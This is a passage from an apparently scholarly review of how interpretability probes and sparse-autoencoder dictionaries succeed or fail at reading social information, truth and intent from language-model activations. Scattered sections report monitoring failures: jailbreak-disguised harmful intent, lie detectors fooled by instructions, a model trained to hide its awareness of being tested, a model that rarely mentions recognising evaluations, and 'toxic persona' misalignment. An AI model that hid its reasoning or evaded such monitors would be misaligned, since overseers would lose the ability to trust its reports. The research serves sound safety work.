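The experiment fits this explanation, since 100 million tokens of user requests, without the replies, produced a better dictionary for the refusal direction than 400 million tokens of web text. A larger dictionary has room for rarer concepts but can still have gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, could list all the boroughs of London, but a dictionary of 34 million features contained features for only about 60 per cent of them.

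### A miss by the instrument

The web-text dictionary gave a false negative about the chatbot. The researchers computed the refusal direction from the same layer of the same model, so the activations contained the information even though the dictionary could not describe it simply. The dictionary had no good feature for refusal because its training text so rarely required one. This differs from the toy model of gating, where the network did not compute the fact on the test inputs.

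A larger study separates the two more clearly. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a user's harmful intent can be detected from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocuous, for example by asking only for a word count. They labeled each prompt by the user's intent, whether or not the model refused.

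An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 even on new datasets and disguises. The best single feature from an autoencoder did much worse and could not fit even the training examples. The original autoencoders were trained on the chat model's activations on pretraining text, formatted as user messages. Further training on chats closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

The rebuilt activations still contained most of the information. A probe trained on them scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the real activations on familiar kinds of prompts, and 0.048 lower on new kinds. The dictionary had therefore spread the information over several features, and an auditor who looked for one feature labelled "harmful intent" would have missed it.

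Flaws in the dictionary may not fully explain the remaining gap. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the linear probe combines several concepts that even a perfect dictionary would list separately. They also found that adding the harmful requests from their probe data to the further training made no significant difference. This should have helped if rarity were the whole problem, although their measurements were noisy.

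A dictionary can also reveal accidental cues in the test data. In an early version, only the harmless set contained questions, which the researchers noticed because a feature for question marks separated the sets so well. A refusal direction computed from badly matched requests could include this kind of difference.

### Features on the tokens that mark turns

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, 2025) looked for features that chat training adds to a model. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of two models at once. Each feature has one activity level shared by both models and a separate direction for each model. If its direction in the base model has almost zero length, the feature contributes only to the chat model.

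Crosscoders were trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using 100 million tokens each of web text and chats. The usual training method produced 3,176 chat-only features, but about two thirds of them were also in the base model. A method that directly limits the number of active features produced 134, and only one of these was also in the base model.

Many of the 134 features concern what the user is asking for or how the model should respond. One responds to personal questions, especially about the model itself. Its activation is 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" Others respond when the user says something false, leaves out necessary information or asks for a summary.

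Several features relate to refusal, and they respond to different things. The stereotype feature was active on a remark about disliking French people but not on a question about how to build a bomb. When the model was given a question about making cheese, steering it with the harmful-instructions feature produced a reply that it could not explain how to make cheese at home, while steering it with the stereotype feature produced a warning against stereotyping. This supports the idea that a single refusal direction combines several more specific judgements.

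Chat models use special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Minder and colleagues found that 40 per cent of the chat-only features, or about 54 of the 134, are active mainly on these tokens, meaning that more than half of their activations occur there. The share varies widely among the features they interpreted:

| What the feature responds to | Share of its activations on turn-marking tokens |
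|---|---|
| The model has just refused | 97% |
| A request for detailed information | 93% |
| A joke | 68% |
| Harmful content in the user's message | 54% |
| Sensitive content in general | 48% |
| Stereotypes about groups of people | 32% |
| Personal questions | 28% |
| A request for harmful instructions | 27% |
| False information from the user | 16% |

These tokens are a natural place for judgements about a request because, at the end of the user's turn, the model has processed the whole message and is about to reply. Emotion scores also best predicted the reply's tone at this point.

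Minder and colleagues also tested how much the turn-marking tokens matter. They fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model, except at those tokens, where they used the chat model's own activations. Keeping the chat model's activations there removed at least about half of the difference in predictions that the base model's activations otherwise caused over the first nine tokens of a reply. Adding the 1,588 most chat-specific features removed roughly as much.

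A test set of plain sentences contains none of these positions. An earlier crosscoder for the same two models, trained without turn markers, had 265 chat-only features among 16,384, or 1.6 per cent. The 3,176 features above make up 4.3 per cent of their dictionary. The missing markers may explain part of the difference, but the earlier dictionary was also much smaller.

But adding the markers to web text is not enough. In the Qwen experiment, the researchers formatted the web text as user messages, markers included, and the resulting dictionary still lacked a clear refusal feature. The markers gave the model a place to assess a request, but the text before them seldom contained a request.

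### Larger dictionaries and mixed data

A dictionary trained without chats can still find features that matter in chats. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after training on bad advice about topics such as car maintenance. Its dictionary had 2.1 million features, about 64 times as many as in the Qwen experiment, and was trained only on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data.

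They ranked the features by how much more active they became on 44 test prompts after the harmful training, then steered the model with the top 1,000. Ten of these controlled the malicious behaviour most strongly. Adding one of them, which they call the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the retrained models.

The dictionary's size probably helped, and the concept may have helped too. Malicious characters are common in fiction and on the web, while requests addressed to an assistant are much rarer there. Wang and colleagues did not compare their dictionary with one trained on chats, so their success doesn't show what their dictionary missed.

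A practical compromise is to train dictionaries on general text first and add chats afterwards. Smith and colleagues compared this with training on chats from the start and with mixing the two, and found little systematic difference as long as the data included the chat model's replies. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, added chats after general text to train dictionaries of up to a million features for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) released the dictionaries that December with tools for studying the models' chat versions. The published evaluations mostly use pretraining text, so they are weak evidence of how well the dictionaries capture harmful requests. McDougall and colleagues list measuring what such dictionaries miss as an open problem.

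Chance also affects which features a dictionary contains. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. In one case, with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, they shared only 30 per cent of their features. The Qwen experiment trained one autoencoder for each combination of model and dataset, so the comparison of 32 features with one comes from a single pair. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because dictionaries trained on the base model's chat activations and on user requests alone also beat the web-text dictionary. But another pair, or a larger chatbot, might have given a quite different ratio.

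A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still have this problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh and Mathai, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on smaller amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction often came close to the reference with far less data, but the features needed more data to match. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, 2 per cent of features had a strict match in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million.

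## Generic test questions during a role-play conversation

Testing a model on chats instead of web text may still miss social knowledge if the test questions are unrelated to the chat. Suppose a user discusses a chatbot's inner life with it for an hour, and the chatbot ends up claiming to be conscious. A researcher who then checks how it represents basic science facts may find nothing unusual. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found this pattern in the chatbot model Gemma 3 27B, whose representation of science facts stayed much the same while its representation of whether it has experiences reversed.

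### Fitting a factuality direction

The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and rewrite each one so the opposite answer was correct. They checked the results by hand. Because "yes" and "no" are right equally often, a probe cannot succeed just by detecting the word "yes".

They gave Gemma each question twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No" already filled in as its reply, and recorded the activations at that word. This let them see how the model represents answers it would not give itself. They then trained a logistic regression on 90 per cent of the questions to predict whether an answer was factually correct.

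Let *φ(q, a)* be the probe's raw score for answer *a* to question *q*. The margin for a set of questions is

*margin = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]*

It is positive when the probe scores the correct answers higher than the wrong ones, and negative when it does the reverse. For example, if "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on the question about sound, that question adds 5. If "No" scores −1 and "Yes" scores 2 on "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences), that question adds −3, because the researchers count "No" as correct.

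The subtraction cancels any shift that affects both answers equally. One of the conversations studied lowered the scores of both correct and wrong answers, which could cause errors in a monitor with a fixed cut-off.

### Opposite day

Developers train chatbots to answer truthfully, so in an ordinary chat the true answer is also the expected one, and a probe may learn to detect either property. To separate the two, Lampinen and colleagues wrote a short conversation in which the user says it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow, and in one the model places the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica.

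After these three turns, the margin on new science questions was negative. A direction fitted on ethical questions also reversed. The accuracy of Gemma's own answers on general facts fell from 99.0 per cent with no preceding conversation to 11.8 per cent on opposite day.

The simplest explanation is that the probe had learned the expected answer, as can happen in Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals. On opposite day the true and expected answers always differ, so a probe that scores far below chance on the true answer scores far above chance on the expected one.

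Lampinen and colleagues then trained a new probe on ordinary and opposite-day versions of the same questions. A probe that detects only the expected answer gets the opposite-day versions wrong. Adding a signal for "it is opposite day" does not help a linear probe, because truth depends on the product of the two signals, as it did in the stories about Noor's milk. A probe that succeeds on both versions must be using another signal that correlates with truth in both settings, though that signal may not correlate with truth in a third.

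### Two replayed conversations

Lampinen and colleagues used the new probe to study two conversations, which they replayed to Gemma under its own name, so it processed another model's words as its own earlier replies. The first was part of an exchange with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, about its supposed consciousness and identity. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) analyses the full exchange, which took place in March 2024 and ran to 49 turns and 43,000 words. The second was a role-play in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, in some Indian traditions) and eventually calls itself a god.

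In both conversations, the margin on generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin on questions about the conversation's subject fell from positive to negative. The accuracy of Gemma's own answers followed a similar pattern:

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
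| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | |
| Chakras | 77.8% | | 0% |

Nobody can check whether Gemma has experiences, so the "correct" answers about consciousness are partly a matter of convention. But the model's representation reversed, regardless of which answers are counted as correct. The questions about chakras are less open to dispute.

A researcher who asked only about science would have concluded that neither conversation changed anything. Adding a few relevant questions to a large generic set would hardly help. Suppose that 95 science questions each contribute 4 to the margin, before and after the conversation, and that five questions about consciousness go from 2 to −2. The average drops only from 3.9 to 3.7, so the researcher has to score the five questions separately to see the reversal.

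Whether a question is generic also depends on the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues count questions such as "Are you a large language model?" as generic, but a role-play in which the model becomes a god is partly about the model's identity. Accuracy on those questions fell by 27 percentage points.

Results for the generic questions were stable partly because the researchers chose which layer to probe by how well it classified held-out generic questions, including after the conversations under study. However, the choice of layer doesn't explain the contrast between generic questions and questions about the conversation's own subject, which appeared in nearly every layer from about a third of the way through the model.

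### Speakers, stories and model size

Gemma might have reacted oddly to the replayed conversations because it had not written the replies. The researchers therefore held the consciousness conversation with Gemma live, changing the user's messages only where Gemma's replies required it. The representations reversed in much the same way as in the replays. A prepared script can therefore evoke the change, which makes such tests easy to run.

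In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Each turn adds only a little to the text the model has read, so the gradual build-up of talk about consciousness can't explain the swings.

The change can also partly reverse within one exchange. The researchers added two turns to the end of the chakras conversation: a message telling the model that it was being evaluated and asking it to review its replies, and a self-critical answer. The margin on chakra questions moved back substantially towards the correct answers but did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin on generic questions shrank, although the model still answered 94.8 per cent of them correctly.

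Stories had much less effect than the conversations. In these tests, the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model's reply contained one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun changed almost nothing. A story about a language model that becomes conscious and shares the tested model's name had a somewhat larger effect.

The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion version showed little change, perhaps because it follows long conversations less well. A researcher who tested only a small model to save money could miss an effect in the larger ones. Qwen3 14B, from another developer, reproduced the opposite-day result, but it answered only 52.2 per cent of the consciousness questions correctly without any prior conversation, so there was no reliable baseline for measuring a reversal.

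The researchers also tested steering, using a separate direction fitted just before the answer to distinguish questions whose answer is "yes" from those whose answer is "no". Without a conversation, steering Gemma along this direction made it answer "yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it answer "no" more often to questions about chakras, while after the consciousness conversation it still favoured "yes". These experiments used a different token position from the factuality probe, so they do not show whether the factuality direction itself influences the model's answers.

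### A role, an expected answer or a failing probe

Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations change to suit the role it is playing. The best evidence is the argument between two copies of the model, where the margin changes with the speaker. The self-critical exchange and the weak effect of stories are also consistent with this explanation.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *The Assistant Axis*. They subtracted a model's average activations when playing many different characters from its average activations as an ordinary assistant. The resulting direction measures how assistant-like the model is at any moment. In simulated conversations with three models, coding and writing tasks kept the models near the assistant end of this direction, while philosophical discussions of AI self-awareness and therapy-like conversations moved them away from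 it.

The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell along this axis. The answer to a science question might therefore look unaffected by the chakras conversation because the question itself brings the model back towards its usual role. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that asking a question may shift the role. Alternatively, the role may persist but include no unusual opinions about sound in a vacuum. Measuring activations along the assistant axis while the model answers would help distinguish these possibilities. If they were still far from the assistant end, the science question would be a poor test of the role.

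Role-playing alone does not reverse a model's representation of truth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) instructed Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin. They compared false statements that the figure would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether", with false statements on similar topics that the figure would have rejected. The model identified itself as the figure in every test, yet the probe scored the two kinds of statement almost alike. The figure's beliefs scored as slightly less false, but still as false.

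A plausible reason for the difference is that the model's earlier replies in the chakras conversation already contained claims like the ones in the test questions, whereas the model has to infer Darwin's beliefs from a description of him. The placement of the statements probably doesn't explain the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues put them in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues probed the model's own replies. However, Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements to the model's turn.

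The reversal could also mean that the probe still tracks the answer expected in context. Training on opposite day rules out only the simplest version of this explanation, since the model may encode the answer expected of a character differently from an answer required by an explicit instruction.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, show how strongly expectation can affect truth probes. In one test, the instructions require an answer in square brackets, and the model's reply to "What is 7+6?" is either "(13)", which is right but breaks the rule, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On Gemma 3 27B, a probe trained on true and false statements had an AUC of 0.035, so it almost always ranked the obedient wrong answer higher. A similar probe, whose training data also included questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, scored 0.988.

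The improved probe also worked during short role-plays. The researchers gave Gemma one of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther, followed by either the true answer to a question or the persona's answer. The probe separated the two with an average AUC of 0.900. It did worst on a wizard from the Harry Potter books, at 0.693. The probe could therefore usually detect truth in the same model that Lampinen and colleagues studied, even when the persona would have said the opposite. However, each test had only one question after a short persona description, and truth might be harder to detect after a long conversation.

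A third possibility is that the probe fails on text unlike its training data. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that unrelated sentences placed before a statement can change its truth score. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions or logic, worked well on the others in Llama 3.3 70B. But these probes scored only about 0.55 when the user expected false statements or the model changed its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, which shows that the model contained information the narrower probes had missed.

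Unfamiliar text alone does not explain the results in Gemma. The probe still worked on science questions after the long conversations, and on questions about consciousness and chakras when there was no conversation. It failed only when questions about consciousness and chakras followed a long conversation. A probe that had stopped working would also be more likely to give a margin near zero than a clear reversal. Retraining cannot have caused the change either, because Lampinen and colleagues used the same direction at every turn. Retraining can be a serious problem elsewhere. In one of Jayabahu's comparisons, a probe refitted for a new prompt scored an AUC of 0.080, while one kept fixed scored 0.986 on the same examples.

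The results depend on the type of probe. Lampinen and colleagues also tried a method that finds a truth direction without labels, by searching for one that scores opposite answers consistently. After a long conversation, its accuracy often fell below chance, even on generic questions.

The role a model is playing best explains when the score reverses, but the experiments do not show whether the truth can still be read from the activations. A researcher could test this by training a probe on both speakers' replies in scripted arguments about many topics. Each speaker would defend the true side half the time, so the probe could not succeed by learning what the current speaker is expected to say. If it then correctly classified both speakers' answers about a new topic, the original probe had missed information that was still in the activations. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a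 better probe might succeed.

### The same subject in a different frame

The conversation about consciousness and the story about a conscious language model share a subject and much of their vocabulary, but only the conversation reversed the representations. Searching a test set for keywords would therefore be a poor way to decide whether it can evoke what the model computes about itself. For example, novels about thinking machines might produce a null result in a model whose representations change markedly during a conversation about its own mind.

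Framing can also affect how a model uses a single claim. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) compared plain statements with the same statements worded as someone's report. In seven model configurations, the models' stated probabilities moved roughly 5 to 25 per cent less with the report wording, and they moved in the wrong direction more often. The study measured the models' answers, so it doesn't show how their activations differed.

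The stories and conversations that Lampinen and colleagues compared also differ in wording and number of turns, so framing may not be the only cause of the gap. A stricter experiment would use the same transcript twice. In one version, the model's lines would appear as its own earlier replies. In the other, the user would paste the transcript and ask for a summary. Both versions would end with the same questions about consciousness. If the margin reversed only in the first version, the cause would be the model's place in the conversation rather than the wording of the transcript.

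## Information that appears only while the model reasons in writing

In the role-play experiments, earlier turns of a conversation changed what the model computed about a later question. A model can also create such context itself by writing out its reasoning before it answers (a chain of thought). Some of what it works out this way is not yet in its activations when it finishes reading the prompt, so a probe at the last prompt token can't detect it, even if the prompt asks for the information directly and the model goes on to answer correctly.

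### The limit on a single pass

Each layer builds on the one below, so a result that first appears at layer 20 can feed only into layer 21 and above, even at later tokens. A model with *L* layers can therefore chain together at most *L* dependent steps by the end of the prompt, however long the prompt is.

Writing a token does raise it. The model uses its last layer to choose the token, which then enters the first layer of the next pass. After *T* written tokens, the longest possible chain is

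*L(T + 1)*

A model with 48 layers that writes 100 tokens before answering goes through 4,848 layer steps in sequence instead of 48. Each token carries little information (at most 17 bits with a vocabulary of about 130,000), but later passes can also use attention to look up activations from earlier tokens.

Models run out of steps much sooner than the formula suggests, because a single inference can take many layers. For example, the lookback that Prakash and colleagues traced in Llama-3-70B delivers the answer to a simple belief question only after layer 56 of 80. If a second inference needed that answer and used the same layers, it could not start in the same pass. The model would have to write the first answer down or have a second copy of the mechanism in its last layers.

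### What Anna thinks Ben thinks

Nested beliefs require this kind of chain. Suppose Ben puts a key in a drawer and leaves the room. Anna moves the key to a jar. Ben sees this through the window, but Anna doesn't notice him. Where does Anna think Ben thinks the key is? The answer is the drawer, although both of them know it is in the jar. A model that gives the key's true location, Anna's own belief or Ben's actual belief will wrongly answer the jar.

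| Written step | What it makes available to the next step |
|---|---|
| Ben left before Anna moved the key from the drawer to the jar. | The order of events, and the question of whether Ben saw the move |
| Ben saw the move through the window. | A fact about Ben that Anna may or may not know |
| Anna did not notice Ben at the window. | The events Ben witnessed as far as Anna knows, which exclude the move |
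| So Anna thinks Ben thinks the key is in the drawer. | The answer |

A probe applied at the end of the question could probably detect whether Ben saw the move, because the story includes that fact. A probe for what Anna thinks Ben thinks might fail at that point but succeed after the third step of the model's written reasoning. Asking what Carl thinks Anna thinks Ben thinks would add another round of checking but barely lengthen the story.

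The table shows which inferences depend on which, but a large model may make all of them in one pass. Written reasoning also doesn't always help with such tasks. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that on theory-of-mind tasks, ordinary models did better when asked to reason step by step, but reasoning models did better when limited in how long they could think. A correct answer doesn't guarantee correct steps. In an example from *OmniToM* (2026), a model answers a false-belief question correctly but misrepresents what Bob believes about Alice's belief. A researcher should therefore probe for the intermediate beliefs as well as the final one.

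### When intermediate results become separable

The most detailed study of intermediate results during reasoning is *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026). It tested models on nested logic expressions such as "((True and False) or (True xor True))", where "xor" means that exactly one side is true. The largest expressions had 31 operations in five levels. Ministral 3 8B Reasoning got 99 per cent of these right when it worked through them in writing, but only 59 per cent when it had to answer at once. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

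If the network handles each level in parallel, five levels need only five rounds of calculation, and this model has more than 30 layers. Its failure without written reasoning therefore shows that its practical limit is well below the theoretical one.

In a second task, the model read a paragraph about an applicant's age, income and similar facts, compared these facts with thresholds, and combined the results into a decision. The task uses information about a person but doesn't require inferring what the person thinks or wants.

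For each operation, the researchers sorted the activations at a given token into two groups, according to whether the operation's correct result was true or false. They then calculated how many dimensions a random projection of the activations typically has to keep for a flat boundary still to separate the groups. If that number is *N\**, the measure, called manifold capacity, is

*α = 2/N\**

A high value means the groups are easy to separate. Unlike a probe score, it doesn't depend on how well someone trained a classifier.

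The capacity for an operation stayed low until the model reached that operation in its reasoning. It rose while the model wrote out the inputs, peaked just before the result appeared in the text, and then fell quickly. It rose again, to a lower peak, when a later operation needed the result. The same pattern appeared in the applicant task, and in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b on the logic puzzles.

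Trained linear probes, by contrast, were more than 90 per cent accurate while the model worked through the next two operations. Chun and colleagues distinguish between information the model retains and information it has ready for use. The written text may also explain part of the difference, because by then it contains the result and a probe may just detect the word.

The late peaks don't show that the model couldn't find the results earlier. Operations at the lowest level combine two constants, as in "True and False", which should be easy in a single pass. Yet the capacity for these operations also peaked when the model reached them in its reasoning. A model may therefore compute something late because it needs earlier steps first, or because it didn't need the result until then.

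### Probes before and during the reasoning

Few experiments on social information compare probes at the end of the prompt with probes at points during the reasoning, and none seem to cover characters' beliefs. The available results don't support a general rule that social information appears only during reasoning.

Some social judgements can be decoded before the model starts reasoning in writing. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes at the last token before the reasoning to predict the model's final answer. The tasks included judging whether a social interaction was acceptable and whether a conclusion followed from its premises. The table gives the results for three of their five models.

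| Model and task | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Probe AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, social | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Gemma 2 9B, logic | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, social | 88.0% | 86.6% | 0.998 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, logic | 72.4% | 83.2% | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, social | 87.0% | 86.4% | 0.998 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, logic | 78.4% | 88.6% | 0.778 |

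Reasoning didn't improve the social judgements, and the probes could predict them almost perfectly in advance. The wording may partly explain this, since people often describe unacceptable acts in disapproving terms. On the logic task, reasoning helped and the early probes did worse. The results differed by whether the task needed several dependent steps, which some social tasks also need.

Awareness of being tested was also slightly easier to detect from the model's activations just before the reasoning than during it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, while keeping any mention of testing out of its reasoning. They tried to predict the sign from activations at 11 positions. The best probe had a median AUC of 0.66 across four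 benchmarks just before the reasoning and 0.61 at its start. Later in the reasoning, scores were near chance on two benchmarks and no higher than 0.65 on a third. Scores reached about 0.70 on the fourth, but the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign there with an AUC of 0.973.

This result may be partly because the section sign mainly followed test-like question formats, which are visible in the prompt, so the model had little to work out. The probes also came from the model before this training and may have transferred poorly. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of their methods, including two more elaborate ones, reliably detects this awareness.

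Predictions of whether a model will comply with a harmful request become more accurate as the model reasons. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, applied a linear probe to growing portions of the reasoning. Its F1 score rose from about 50 out of 100 with no reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. However, the probe predicts the model's response, which depends on more than the model's view of the user's intentions. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested gpt-oss-20b with a teammate pressing it to reveal a secret, and predicted leaks with an AUC of 0.82 before the reasoning and 0.91 during it.

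On general-knowledge and science questions, how early a probe can read a model's final answer depends on difficulty. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU, a benchmark that mostly tests recall, probes could read the answer almost from the first written step. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they started near chance and improved gradually. Stopping the models once the probe was confident cut the written tokens by up to 80 per cent on MMLU but only 30 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

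Model size also matters. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the probe's accuracy started near chance even on MMLU. A large model may have immediate access to information that a small model can produce only by reasoning.

The type of probe could also have produced a false negative in this study. Linear probes on single tokens scored near chance at every layer and position. The successful probes combined activations from all tokens up to a given point, using learned weights that favoured the most useful ones. Flat single-token scores are therefore weak evidence that reasoning adds no information.

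### A missing attachment

In one transcript, a user asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the payment term in a supposedly attached contract, but there is no attachment. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "surprised" emotion vector was barely active on the user's message but rose sharply in the model's written reasoning, most of all at "However", "I don't see" and "There's no file".

A researcher who applied the "surprised" vector only to the user's message would conclude that nothing surprising had happened. The limit on sequential steps is unlikely to explain why the vector is inactive there, because checking whether a document follows the request is a simple task. The model may have encoded the document's absence earlier without activating the vector, which responds to surprise rather than to missing files. A probe trained on requests with and without their attachments could test this at the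 end of the user's message.

The transcript is also a single example, which the researchers picked from those where the vector was most active. The vector peaks on phrases that would suggest surprise to any reader, so it may partly reflect the model's choice of words.

### Text that gives the answer away

Any probe applied along a chain of thought can succeed just by detecting an answer the model has already written. Once the reasoning contains "Anna thinks Ben thinks the key is in the drawer", for example, the probe only has to detect "drawer". A rising score may then show only that the answer has entered the text.

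A baseline that uses the written reasoning up to the same token can show whether a probe detects information beyond the text, as long as the baseline doesn't solve the problem itself. Boppana and colleagues asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answer the reasoning had indicated so far, and let it reply that there was none yet. On MMLU, their probes scored far higher than this baseline early in the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, the two improved at similar rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1, so the rise in the probe score is weaker evidence of information beyond the text.

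The text explains less of the probes' performance in predicting compliance than in the experiment with the secret, where Raghav found that a classifier that counts words came close to the probes. When the reasoning was limited to 500 tokens, Chan and colleagues' probe scored 69 on one set of harmful requests, compared with 52 for the best text-based method.

A model can also recognise something without writing it down. Donnelly and her co-authors cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent of evaluations when asked afterwards, but mentioned without being asked that it was being evaluated in only 2.3 per cent of cases.

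Deleting the concluding sentence is not enough to remove the text's influence, because clues to the answer may be spread throughout the reasoning. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) locates the earliest passage that states the full answer and, for logic-grid puzzles, also records when each part of the solution first appears. Partial statements also matter for nested beliefs, since "Anna did not notice Ben" nearly settles the answer. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) inserted fixed pieces of reasoning into prompts and found that their benefit came mainly from their words and short phrases, and much less from the overall order of the steps.

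A different check is to insert reasoning written by another model. If a probe works just as well when the inserted text is given to a model too weak to solve the problem, the probe probably needs only the text. Results are harder to interpret when the inserted reasoning reaches a wrong conclusion, because the model may adopt that conclusion. In experiments by Cox and colleagues, removing the reasoning changed at most 20 per cent of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But on a task about spotting anachronisms, inserting mistaken reasoning changed more than half of the answers in every model. The informative cases are those where the model's answer differs from the inserted conclusion. If the probe's output still matches that conclusion, the probe is detecting the words rather than the model's own answer.

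Researchers can also probe just before the conclusion appears, but the activations at that point already prepare the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied this with puzzles in which a model chooses among several named candidates. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe identified the final answer 18 per cent of the time at the end of the prompt, which is chance level. Its accuracy was still 18 per cent sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named the answer, then rose to 39 per cent four tokens before and 86 per cent one token before.

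To find out what the late probe was detecting, the researchers looked at points in the reasoning where the model was about to mention a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. There, a probe for the next candidate mentioned was correct 97 per cent of the time, while a probe for the final answer was correct 22 per cent, close to its chance level of 19 per cent. Replacing the activations just before one candidate's name with those from before another's changed the next name in 70 per cent of cases but almost never changed the final answer.

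This pattern did not hold for Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions. With a probe that used all the preceding reasoning, the final answer was much easier to read than the next option mentioned. It was readable even before the model had referred to any option. The two experiments differ in model, task, position and probe. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors but could not, because some of the probes did not train properly. They rightly did not treat those failures as evidence that the information was absent.

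The capacity peaks in the logic puzzles could also reflect the model preparing to write its next word, because they come right before it writes "True" or "False". Capacity rises a second time when a later operation uses an earlier result. To test this second rise, the researchers had the model write asterisks in place of the inputs. The capacity for those inputs still rose, so the model was not merely preparing to write them. The researchers did not run this control for the first peak, although its rise begins while the model is still writing the inputs.

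Some models reason in extra internal steps that produce no text, so their intermediate results don't appear in writing. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that linear probes could read an intermediate result well across all six of these steps. This supports the idea that additional passes through a model can carry intermediate results without text.

For the story about the key, a researcher could insert the sentence "I will check this once more" after the third written step and probe its last token, keeping the next word the same in every story. The stories would vary which container held the key first and whether Anna noticed Ben. Because the answer would depend on the combination of the two, a classifier that only counts words should stay near chance. The model might be unable to answer without reasoning, and a probe might fail at the end of the question but succeed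 after the inserted sentence. If a weak model reading the same steps then doesn't produce the same score, the most likely explanation is that the written steps allowed the original model to work out what Anna thinks Ben thinks.

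## Player skill in models trained only on chess games

The written record of a chess game lists the moves in order, as in "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and contains no words about people. But a model predicting the next move in a game between humans will do better if it can tell how strong the players are, because a beginner often overlooks a threat that an expert would see at once. This makes chess cleaner than stories or conversations for testing whether a network computes something about people that is never stated in its input.

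### Estimating strength from the moves

The first demonstration came from *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024). Karvonen trained two small language models on 16 million games from Lichess, a free chess website. One had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. Both learned only to predict the next character in a game's text, without being given the rules, the board or the players' ratings. Even so, linear probes on the larger model correctly identified the contents of 99.6 per cent of squares.

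Karvonen then probed for the strength of the player with the white pieces. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which are calculated from results. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

*1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))*

A 200-point lead gives an expected score of 0.76, and a 500-point lead gives 0.95. After each game, a player's rating rises or falls according to how far the result differed from the expected score. Only differences between ratings matter, and ratings on one website may run higher than those on another. Lichess uses a related system, Glicko-2, which also records how uncertain each rating is.

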